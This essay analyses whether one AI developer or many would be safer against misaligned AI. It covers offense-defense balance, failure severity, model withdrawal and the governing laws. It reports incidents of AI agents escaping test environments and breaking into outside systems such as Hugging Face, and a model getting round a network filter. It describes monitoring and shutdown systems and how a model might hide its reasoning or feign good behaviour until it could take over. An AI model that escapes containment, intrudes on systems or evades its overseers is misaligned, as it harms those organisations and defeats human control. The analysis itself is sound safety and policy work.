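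Finding a flaw is often easier than fixing it safely. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when a break-in works, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender's AI has no such signal, and it acts on systems that people are using, so a bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. People therefore have to approve its actions, which lengthens defence time in the lag-attack-defence model.

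Defenders are under increasing pressure. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models recently solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw. The NCSC responded by advising organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours.

This is only partial evidence about how AI systems would fare against one another. Most of the attackers are people using models months behind the frontier, but the most worrying misaligned system would be at the frontier. Their targets are mostly ordinary organisations, many of which neglect security, and a frontier developer's system might defend itself far better. Criminals also want money or secrets, and their victims usually recover. A system seeking control would try to ensure that no rival could recover, and it might hide until it was ready.

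The break-ins by AI systems themselves are somewhat more relevant here. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Good security practice would have stopped many of these intrusions. But the models were pursuing assigned tasks, so the incidents don't show how well the same defences would work against a system trying to seize power.

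### Spreading the means of defence

In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) thinks a world with many AI systems is safer than one that depends on a single perfectly designed system, because so many people would have the means to protect themselves. He expects accidents and malicious use, but points out that plural societies have proved resilient and that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI is different.

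This is a stronger argument about tyranny than about misalignment. Past societies made their mistakes with technologies that didn't pursue aims of their own, and their survival is weak evidence about a technology with which one mistake might be fatal. A reader of Naam's essay compared his plural world to one with "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". Spreading those wouldn't make anybody safer, because owning a weapon doesn't protect its owner from someone else's. The essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* takes a middle position, concluding that people could survive with a handful of superintelligences controlled by a few governments, but not indefinitely.

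Since 2023 Vitalik Buterin has argued for a more selective approach, which he calls defensive acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software, and spread them widely so that people don't have to depend on one powerful protector.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula shows why it matters whether a new model goes to everyone or to defenders first. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 20, which leaves the attacker 16 it can use. If a powerful new model becomes available to everyone and both sides find 40, the attacker can use 24. If only the defender gets the model and finds 40, the attacker can use 12. Spreading general capability, as Naam recommends, leaves the attacker with fewer than 16 usable flaws only once both sides find more than 80, whereas giving defenders a head start lowers the number immediately. Kirk-Giannini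 and Goldstein likewise recommend finding and patching flaws in advance, which shortens defence time.

Biology is the hardest case for this approach because a pathogen copies itself, while people have to manufacture and deliver a vaccine. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, sums up a common exchange in which one side warns that AI will help somebody make a bioweapon and the other answers that AI will make a vaccine. The vaccine could come too late even if the defender's AI is as good as the attacker's. If an engineered disease starts with 100 cases and doubles every three days, it reaches about 100 million cases in 60 days, well before a vaccine that takes 100 days is ready.

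Defences already in place could change that result. If air filters and protective equipment lengthened the doubling time to six days, the disease would take 120 days to reach 100 million cases, and the vaccine would arrive 20 days before then. But an attacker could use a more contagious pathogen or release several at once, so attackers may still have the advantage in biology even after a great deal of preparation.

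A partial improvement in defence isn't always safe. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, which models two states that choose how heavily to arm, finds that they do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, because they then need expensive arsenals to deter each other and the wars they do fight are large. If the same were true of rival AI systems, people could suffer more from a long, evenly matched conflict than from a short one. Filters and vaccines avoid much of this danger because they protect people without threatening anyone, and they would be just as useful against a misaligned system from a lone developer.

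## How much harm could a single failure do?

Even if well-behaved systems eventually contain a misaligned one, it may do a great deal of harm first. How many such failures the world can withstand depends on how much harm each one does.

### What makes a failure severe

One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 specialists, described a coding agent that deleted part of a company's live database while working through a checklist it had written for itself. The expert put the damage at perhaps thousands of dollars, but expected mayhem if an agent made the same mistake in the US government's records of airline passengers. The harm from a single mistake depends on how much access the agent has and how many people rely on the system it breaks.

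The harm from a failure depends partly on the system's capability, because a weak system might only delete records, while a strong one could alter them without anyone noticing. Detecting the failure quickly matters most when the damage spreads. If a fault ruins ten computers an hour, discovering it after 10 hours instead of 20 halves the damage. If it starts with one computer and the number doubles every hour, discovering it 10 hours sooner cuts the damage from about a million computers to about a thousand. Some harm is easier to reverse than others. A company can restore deleted records from a backup, but nobody can reverse a death or make a stolen secret private again.

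A rough way to combine these factors is

lasting harm = share of important services the system can reach × share of those it damages before anyone stops it × share of the damage that nobody can repair

More capable and faster systems can damage a larger share of the services they reach. Suppose a system can reach 60% of services and damages half of those. If people can repair nine-tenths of the damage, the lasting harm is 3% of all services. If they can repair none of it, the lasting harm is 30%. Good backups can therefore reduce lasting harm as much as a tenfold cut in the number of services the system can reach.

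### One model behind everything

Concentration makes a single failure more harmful because more of the economy depends on one model. Suppose one developer's model runs every hospital, bank and power grid, and has a 10% chance of a failure that takes them all down. The expected loss is 10% of services. Now suppose five developers each serve a fifth of the customers, their models fail independently at the same rate, and the remaining developers can take on the customers of one failed developer but no more. The chance of at least one failure rises from 10% to 41%, but the expected loss falls to 1.8% because a single failure no longer leaves any customers without service.

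Spare capacity is less useful if developers tend to fail together. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, the expected loss with five developers is 5.9%. Having five developers also helps less if most customers choose the same one, or if all five rent computers from the same company. Another expert in the survey worried that a breakdown at one of a few huge cloud providers could affect many AI systems at once.

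Harm that comes from capability alone doesn't shrink in this way. Dividing the customers among five companies gives each model a fifth of the access, but doesn't cut its ability to design a pathogen to a fifth. Diffusion therefore makes failures smaller when the danger comes from how widely people rely on a system, but only makes them more numerous when the danger comes from what the system can do.

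### What the experts expected

The survey is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025, with experts from 37 countries. They asked the experts to rate 24 AI risks over the next five years, skipping any outside their expertise. For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy.

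On average, the experts who rated misaligned AI gave it about a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the figure fell to 9%.

Both figures count a $100 billion financial loss as a catastrophe, so neither is a forecast of an AI takeover. Forecasting tournaments that used stricter definitions, in one case 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The researchers caution that they chose the experts for their knowledge of AI risks, not their forecasting record, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

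The experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, so the average is a poor guide to what any one of them thought. A 17% average could come from a panel that agreed on 17%, or from one in which half said 34% and half said zero. The experts were also divided in their written comments. Some thought a serious misalignment failure was unlikely but could be "rapidly catastrophic" if it happened. The expert who expected an ecosystem of narrow systems predicted many small misalignments that would do real economic and social damage, and another thought that misalignment across many agents could cost billions without any single catastrophe. Others doubted that present kinds of AI could have aims of their own.

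The experts gave competition between developers a 16.6% chance of leading to catastrophic harm and the centralisation of power an 18% chance. With precautions, those estimates fell to 7% and 11%. This is weak evidence that competition is easier to control, though the centralisation category is mostly about inequality and human power, not misalignment. The researchers also didn't ask whether one developer or many would be safer.

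### The break-ins of 2026

The survey ended before the best-documented failures. In May 2026, OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and began communicating on a German programming wiki. In *OpenAI Agents Break Out of Testing and Hijack German Wiki*, Rigsby reports that more than 15,000 edits appeared there.

The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents taking a hacking test ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials. The agents then gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI, but OpenAI's customers and products were unaffected. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Hugging Face had found no evidence of tampering with its public models, its public datasets or the software it distributes.

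OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, Claude accessed several hundred rows of data in a live database. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded was available for about an hour before the software repository's automatic defences removed it. In August, the UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI about a hacking test in which models had gone outside the permitted targets 19 times. OpenAI says one of its models was responsible for two of these cases and another laboratory's models for the rest.

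The harm was modest, but the responses were slow. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, and nobody found it until late July. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. OpenAI's agents first gained forbidden internet access on 26 May, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July. After obtaining their first Hugging Face credentials, the agents took only about two days to gain administrator-level access in several of Hugging Face's clusters. If they had been trying to destroy data, they would have had days to do it.

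A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The small amount of harm done is therefore poor evidence of how much harm such systems could do. A system with the same access and a reason to do damage could have done far more.

In another respect, the incidents may exaggerate the danger from AI products, because both companies ran these tests without their usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. That finding is less reassuring about the models that developers use internally before adding such protections.

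The incidents also can't show how common large failures are compared with small ones, because the public knows only about failures that somebody found and chose to disclose. No record can include a failure that nobody survives, so the absence of one is weak evidence that such a failure is unlikely.

### Would small failures come first?

In many fields, minor accidents greatly outnumber disasters, and people learn to prevent the disasters by studying the accidents. If AI failures also range from minor to disastrous, systems that are weak or poorly placed to do harm should produce many small failures before any system is strong enough to do irreparable harm. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and its response fits this pattern of learning from smaller failures. It paused some training, moved staff to security and safety, and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to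 tests like the one that led to the attack. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

But companies can ignore warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving one another messages and using the internet without permission, yet the leaders who responded to an outage in July didn't know how significant the agents' behaviour was. The company repaired the affected service and restarted its tests, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Small failures can also encourage larger ones. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded models for succeeding by unintended means, which may have reinforced the behaviour.

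The opposite view is that the first serious failure is final. A system that could take control, and knows its developer would correct it if it were caught, has good reason to behave well until it expects to succeed. It would therefore not produce small or medium-sized failures first. Most warnings would come from weaker systems, and what developers learned from them might not apply to stronger ones. Correcting the failures they did see could also backfire, because training models against a monitor of their reasoning can encourage them to hide that reasoning, as Großmann notes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls for a halt because it fears a final failure.

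The 2026 incidents fit the first picture better, because the agents made little effort to hide from people and gained nothing that would have made them hard to stop. But the incidents are only weak evidence about what stronger systems would do, because both pictures predict visible failures from systems too weak to take over.

An invented example shows what each picture implies for the number of developers. Suppose each developer has an independent 10% chance of a final failure once its systems are powerful enough, and a single final failure would cause a catastrophe. Suppose also that if a developer has learned from an earlier small failure, its own or another developer's, its chance falls to 1%.

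| Chance that each developer has a small failure first | Risk with one developer | Risk with five that share what they learn | Risk with five that keep it private |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 41% | 41% |
| 20% | 8.2% | 17% | 35% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 25% |

If each developer has an even chance of a small failure and they share what they learn, five are nearly as safe as one, because there is a 97% chance that at least one will have a small failure that warns the others. If they keep their failures private, the risk is about four times as high. So people who expect warnings can reasonably accept several developers if those developers tell one another what went wrong, but people who expect the first serious failure to be final should want as few attempts as possible.

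Anthropic's search shows the benefit of sharing. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have taken longer to notice its own break-ins. But such sharing is largely voluntary. The newsletter Platformer points out that nobody required OpenAI to publish so much detail, and eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* says companies have considerable freedom to decide which of their agents' actions to disclose. A company in a race has a reason to keep an embarrassing failure quiet, and so does a lone developer, which has no rivals to expose it.

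Warnings also have to persuade people outside the companies. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that its writer used to think extinction was unlikely, partly because they expected politicians and the public to react once the danger became real. After the Hugging Face attack, the writer still hoped for this but thought society was mostly not waking up to the danger.

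### When small failures add up

Even if no single failure is catastrophic, many failures together can be. Großmann argues that a very low failure rate is not reassuring when people use a system millions of times, especially if one failure can spread to other systems. The six runs that Anthropic found are about one in every 23,500 runs. At that rate, a million runs in the same faulty test environment would produce about 43 break-ins.

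Suppose, using invented figures, that people use AI systems a billion times a day and one use in a million goes badly wrong, or a thousand a day. If the average failure cost about $55,000, the total would reach $100 billion in five years, enough to count as catastrophic in the Delphi study. The total would be the same whether one developer or five supplied the systems. But a lone developer could correct a common fault for everyone at once, provided it can withdraw the faulty model, whereas five would each have to find and correct their own.

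Adding up the losses can also understate the harm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe an accumulative catastrophe, in which each disruption leaves society less stable and less able to respond to the next, until its systems break down together. Suppose recovering from a disruption takes ten days and emergency services can deal with only one at a time. They keep up if one arrives every 12 days, but if one arrives every eight days, about nine are waiting by the end of a year, even though each disruption is no worse. Diffusion could then be dangerous even though it makes each failure smaller, because failures would come more often.

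Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also stress that the risks from AI are spread over time. Even if a developer gets the first human-level AI right, a later system could still cause a catastrophe. This counts against a plan in which one careful developer solves alignment once and others can then be less careful.

They describe another kind of accumulation that requires no misaligned system. Each company or government hands a little more work and authority to AI because its competitors are doing so, and each system does what its owner wants, until people have little influence over the result. Competition between AI developers could speed this up by making the systems better and cheaper. But a single developer wouldn't prevent it, because that developer's customers would still compete with one another.

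## Can a misaligned model be withdrawn once it is found?

If a faulty model does some harm every day, the total harm depends on how long it stays in use. The number of developers affects how quickly a model can be withdrawn, meaning taken out of use everywhere, once somebody finds a fault in it. A lone developer can switch off every copy of its model, but this may leave its customers with nothing to use instead. If there are several developers, customers have alternatives, but nobody can switch off all the models. A developer that has published a model's parameters can no longer withdraw it.

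### Five steps

Before a faulty model is out of use, somebody has to

1. notice the fault;
2. decide that it is serious enough to act on;
3. have the authority to act;
4. reach every copy of the model; and
5. replace the work that the model was doing.

| Step | One dominant provider | Several providers that each host their own model | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The provider can see all use, but no rival checks its work | Each provider sees only its own customers, but rivals can test one another's models | Anyone can examine the model, but nobody sees all the use |
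| Decide | The provider judges its own product | Each judges its own product and may lose customers to rivals | Each user decides |
| Authority | The provider has it | Each has it over its own model only | Nobody has it over every copy |
| Reach | Every copy, unless one has leaked | Every copy of its own model, unless one has leaked | Impossible |
| Replace | Hard, unless a trusted older model is ready | Easier, if rivals have spare capacity and don't share the fault | Easy for users who are willing to switch |

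*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), set out an early framework for withdrawing a model. It divided the developer's job into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. It also discussed why a company might hesitate to withdraw a model, including harm to its own business and the difficulty of coordinating with others.

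Withdrawing a model completely is the most drastic correction. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up, lists milder ones. A developer can restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, disable some of its features, or forbid some uses. The paper recommends setting thresholds for these corrections.

Partial restrictions avoid much of the disruption of replacing a model. If a coding model deletes failing tests, a company could remove the model's permission to edit tests and keep using it for everything else. But this works only if the developer understands the fault. If the model has hidden aims, nobody knows which features are safe to leave on.

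### Noticing a fault and stopping it

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that should have been offline found a gap in a network filter and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

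OpenAI now has a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

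With this system, the September run would have ended about 19 minutes after the model broke the rules, instead of nearly three hours after. It would have taken most of those 19 minutes to notice the problem.

If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. This matters because a misaligned model might try to disable the mechanism that stops it, as models did in the experiments on protecting other AI systems. But Control Room covers research, and OpenAI uses other means to take its public services offline. Between research and release, OpenAI's staff use a new model for ordinary work. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the company's safety rules, a model at that stage can reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and its internal infrastructure.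 This access would give a misaligned model far more opportunity to interfere with attempts to stop it.

Other incidents took much longer to end, for different reasons.

| Incident | Time to notice | Time from noticing to stopping |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model contacts an outside chatbot, September 2026 | Up to 15 minutes | About two and a half hours |
| Claude models break into real systems, from April 2026 | About three months | Less than a day |
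| OpenAI agents use the internet without permission, from late May 2026 | A few days | About seven weeks |

Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the same day it began searching its records, so almost all of the delay came before it noticed the problem. At OpenAI, one team had seen the agents' behaviour early, but the company was slow to decide to act. A faster way to shut the systems down would have made little difference in either case.

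Developers can take months to notice what a model has done, even when the evidence is on a public website. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. The police, whose system marked the tip as spam, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic made the incident public on 9 October, 83 days after it happened. TechSpot describes a similar delay at OpenAI. Its agent got around restrictions on an Australian health statistics portal in June, but the Australian authorities didn't hear about it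 until September.

A provider that hosts its own model can at least search its records afterwards, as Anthropic did. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one outside partner built all the tests in which those break-ins happened. If several developers used the same faulty tests, each would have to search its own records, and the first to find the problem would have to tell the others. The publisher of an open-weight model has no records of what other people's copies have done.

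### Will a company withdraw its own product?

OpenAI has several times decided against its own commercial interest. In August 2026, it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, which Fortune (2026) reports was the first time it had paused any development over safety. OpenAI had judged that Astra, an unreleased model, posed a "Critical" risk in cybersecurity, and its written policy committed it to pausing at that level. Such a commitment makes it easier to decide to pause because the company has already settled how serious a risk must be. However, a company can also rewrite its policy, as several have.

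After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It decided not to resume training the model involved, and to start a new run with more alignment work instead. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra during this period. The company's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. On 23 October, the company said that its frontier training had resumed without internet access (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

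OpenAI had not yet released any of these models, so the decisions delayed its work but took nothing away from customers. They are therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI would quickly withdraw a model that millions of people relied on.

OpenAI has also tried to get information about faults to the people who can act on it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports a new process for raising safety issues inside the company. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, and an internal safety group settles any disagreement. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety decisions. The new process might have shortened the seven-week delay in the table, but it leaves the judgement with the company and its own board.

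Withdrawing a model costs a company more if it has rivals, because the customers it sends to them may never come back. A lone provider can expect its customers to return because they have nowhere else to go. But it also has no competitor looking for faults in its model, and customers who can't do without the model may press the provider to keep it running.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, a chatbot model released in May 2024, shows how fast a provider can withdraw a model and how users can delay the withdrawal. On 28 April 2025, three days after releasing an update that made the model excessively flattering, OpenAI began removing the update. Restoring the previous version took about a day. This was close to the ideal case, because the company could see the fault, controlled every copy, and had an older version ready.

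Retiring the whole model was harder. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. They said they needed more time to move some of their work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

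OpenAI tried again six months later, announcing on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). By then only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, or 100,000 people for every 100 million users. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who still resisted by trying to recreate the model.

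OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that even then GPT-4o would remain available through the API, the service that lets other companies build products on OpenAI's models. VentureBeat had earlier reported a separate timetable for ending API access, with extended warning for developers. A company that needed to withdraw a dangerous model would have to end all of this access at once, including the access it normally keeps open for business customers.

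OpenAI retired GPT-4o because it had newer models, not because it thought GPT-4o was dangerous. Users might be more willing to give up a model if they knew it was dangerous. But they may be especially reluctant to lose a misaligned model if they enjoy its fault, such as the flattery that can result from rewarding a model for pleasing its users.

### When customers can switch

In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on its military use. The Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase it out, even though other companies sold competing models. This suggests that an institution that has built a model into its work may need months to replace it, whereas a person using a chatbot can switch in minutes. But the six months was a deadline, so the work itself could take more or less time, and court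 challenges to the ban make the case harder to interpret.

If there is only one provider, replacing a misaligned model could take even longer, because somebody might first have to build another one. The provider can avoid this delay by keeping an older model ready, as OpenAI did in April 2025. But an older model only helps if it lacks the fault, and a rival's model is somewhat more likely to lack it.

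Having several providers offers the least protection when their models share a fault, because each company has to decide separately to withdraw its model. If each of five companies had an independent 80% chance of doing so within a month, the chance that all five did would be only 33%. The first company to act might also achieve little, since its customers would move to a rival's equally faulty model. Governments or the companies could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on the conditions under which every company would withdraw its model.

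If a developer refused to withdraw a misaligned model, the cloud company whose computers run it could in principle cut it off. But the cloud company would know even less about the fault than the developer does, and it might be the developer's competitor or investor.

### Why nobody can recall published parameters

When Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters in November, it gave up the ability to withdraw the model. Anyone who has downloaded the files can run them without contacting the company and share copies with others. Moonshot AI could delete its download page and ask other sites to do the same, but it can't erase the files from other people's computers. It could publish a corrected version, but couldn't make anybody install it. Users can also alter their copies, so a search for the original files would miss some of them.

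Pressure on large hosts could still stop most people from using a faulty open-weight model. Many customers reach open-weight models through marketplaces such as OpenRouter because the biggest models need expensive hardware. If the hosts stopped offering the faulty model, those customers would have to switch. The only users left would be people with their own hardware who hadn't heard about the fault, didn't believe in it, or didn't care. Reducing use this much would be a great improvement if harm is proportional to use, but not if a single copy can cause a catastrophe.

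Open-weight models do have advantages at the other steps. Outside researchers can examine the parameters directly and may find a fault that the developer missed or concealed. Publishing weights also makes it easier to withdraw other companies' models, because if the only provider of closed models had to shut its system down, its customers could switch to open-weight models that nobody can take away.

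The danger from an old open-weight model may fall over time as defenders get better tools, because the published copy doesn't improve by itself. But people can keep training it, and cheaper hardware lets more of them run it. The best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier, which limits the harm they can do now. If developers keep publishing models that far behind an advancing frontier, they will eventually publish ones as dangerous as any closed model today.

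A developer can't always withdraw a closed model either. Someone who steals the parameters can do as much with them as someone who downloads an open model's parameters legally, and a misaligned model might copy itself to a computer that its developer doesn't control. Some of a withdrawn model's faults may also survive in models that other developers distilled from it.

### Daily harm and days in use

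If a fault does about the same harm each day, then

harm from a failure = daily harm × days until withdrawal

Suppose, with invented figures, that a misaligned model serving every customer does $10 million of harm a day. Each provider has an independent 10% chance of such a failure. It takes 30 days to notice the fault and decide to act. A lone provider's customers then need 90 days to move to something new, and the provider keeps the faulty model running until then. With five equal providers, each failure does $2 million of harm a day, and the customers need only 15 days to move to a rival.

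| Arrangement | Days until withdrawal | Harm from each failure | Expected number of failures | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider, no substitute ready | 120 | $1,200 million | 0.1 | $120 million |
| One provider, safe older model ready in a day | 31 | $310 million | 0.1 | $31 million |
| Five providers that host their own models | 45 | $90 million | 0.5 | $45 million |
| Five open-weight models, with a tenth of the use continuing after 45 days | Never complete | $154 million in the first year | 0.5 | $77 million |

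Five providers have five times as many failures as one on average, but each failure affects a fifth as many customers, so the average number of customers affected is the same. The two arrangements differ only in how long a faulty model stays in use. Five providers do better than a single provider with no substitute ready, but worse than a single provider that has kept a safe older model. A government that preferred a single developer could therefore make that choice much safer by requiring the developer to maintain a fallback and practise switching to it.

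If all five providers shared the fault, their customers would have no sound model to move to and would need the full 90 days. Expected harm would rise to $120 million, the same as with one provider. At a correlation of 0.5, it would be about $83 million.

The lone provider could end the harm sooner by shutting the model down before its customers had a replacement. Suppose the outage would cost them $50 million a day, or $4.5 billion over 90 days, while leaving the faulty model on for those 90 days would do $900 million of harm. Even a provider that cared only about the public would then leave the model on. It would shut the model down only if it thought the harm exceeded $50 million a day, and early in an incident it might have little idea of the true figure. So a provider that can reach every copy within seconds may still take months to withdraw its model.

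The formula doesn't fit failures that do most of their damage at once. If a model helps to release a pathogen on its first day in use, withdrawing it on the second day prevents very little of the harm.

### What governments can order

The European Commission has had the power to act against general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. *Article 93* of the European Union's AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as preventing further supply and recall as getting back or disabling systems that users already have.

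The European Commission calls technical dialogue with companies its first tool of choice and says it may use formal powers when dialogue isn't enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. The article describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures. This sequence gives companies a fair hearing, but a model that is doing harm every day would continue to do so during weeks of dialogue.

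The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* puts the maximum fine at 3% of global revenue and says the powers apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Refusing a request for information is an offence in itself. An American company might therefore withdraw a model worldwide to avoid a dispute, but the Commission can restrict supply only in the European market.

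That power also depends on somebody supplying the model. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. This can include an open-weight model that a company gives away. It fits much less well with a model that a developer uses only for its own research, which is where the worst incidents of 2026 happened. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules, mainly covers released models. It covers internal use only in some cases, when a model might get around human oversight.

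American law gives governments much less power. No federal statute lets an agency order a developer to withdraw a model because it is misaligned, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Agencies can stop buying a model, as the Claude ban showed, but this leaves it available to everyone else. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission required the photo company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models built from users' pictures. The agency acted because the company had deceived its customers, so the case is a precedent for forced deletion but not for withdrawing a model because it is misaligned.

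California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It doesn't give the state the power to recall a model. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so the rule wouldn't have shortened the three months in which nobody noticed Claude's break-ins.

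European and American laws provide no way to remove a published model from every computer that holds it. The European Commission could order Moonshot AI to stop supplying Kimi in Europe, and European hosts would probably remove it, but copies elsewhere would keep running. A government can fully control such a model only before its developer publishes it, and neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law requires a developer to get approval first.

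## What do published analyses and forecasts assume?

Authors who recommend either one AI developer or many seldom address all five quantities. Most take a definite view on two or three and omit the rest, so they can reach opposite conclusions without disagreeing about any quantity they both address.

Forethought's 2024 research note is about whether to merge Western projects. Its later note, *An international project to develop AGI*, is about a single project that several countries would own. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The table compares these three with MIRI's position, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's work, Naam's essay and Gan's model.

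| Analysis | Chance of failure (*p*) | Correlation of failures | Lead | Containment | Severity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought on one Western project | Racing raises it, but regulation can limit racing | Not stated | A merger might lengthen or shorten the American lead | Not stated | Not stated | A merger is probably net bad |
| Forethought on an international project | A slower pace lowers it | Not stated | A monopoly allows pauses of a few months | People can control or pay human-level AI | Not stated | Tentatively one project, with no single country in control |
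| AI Futures Project | High in a race, much lower after years of work | Not stated | Short, and the leader won't slow down alone | Works at human level but not on superintelligence | Possible extinction | Slow everyone down and let dozens of companies catch up |
| MIRI | Close to certain for superintelligence | Not stated | Not stated | People can't contain a superintelligence | Extinction | Halt everyone |
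| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein | 90% in their example | Low, since about a tenth of systems are aligned | Probably long enough for the first system to win | Depends on whether attack or defence is quicker | A misaligned winner controls the future | Tentatively many |
| Naam | Accidents will happen, but no figure | Not stated | Not stated | People protect themselves with their own AI | Society recovers | Many |
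| Gan | Rises with speed and with the number of rivals | Developers' dangers simply add up | Nobody starts ahead | None | Ruins every developer | A common pace for everyone |

The published analyses and forecasts give a figure for the correlation between developers' failures less often than for any other assumption in the table. This omission is serious because at a correlation of 0.5, the number of developers matters only half as much as it would if failures were independent.

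### One project, under one country or several

Forethought's main conclusion in 2024 was that nobody should be confident that centralising Western AI development would be good. Its best guess was that centralising would be net bad, mainly because it would concentrate power, and it expected little effect on the risk of an AI takeover. Merging the Western companies' work into one project would end the racing between them, but governments could temper that racing through regulation anyway. China would probably respond by speeding up and by trying harder to steal the project's models.

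The judgement about takeover depends on how good the regulation would be. If governments could only impose a rule like Gan's one-year delay, which leaves the risk at 47%, a merger would cut it to 5.8%, at least in a world without a Chinese rival. Forethought thinks regulation could feasibly remove the bad effects of racing, but someone who disagreed could accept most of the rest of the note and still think a merger would make misalignment less likely.

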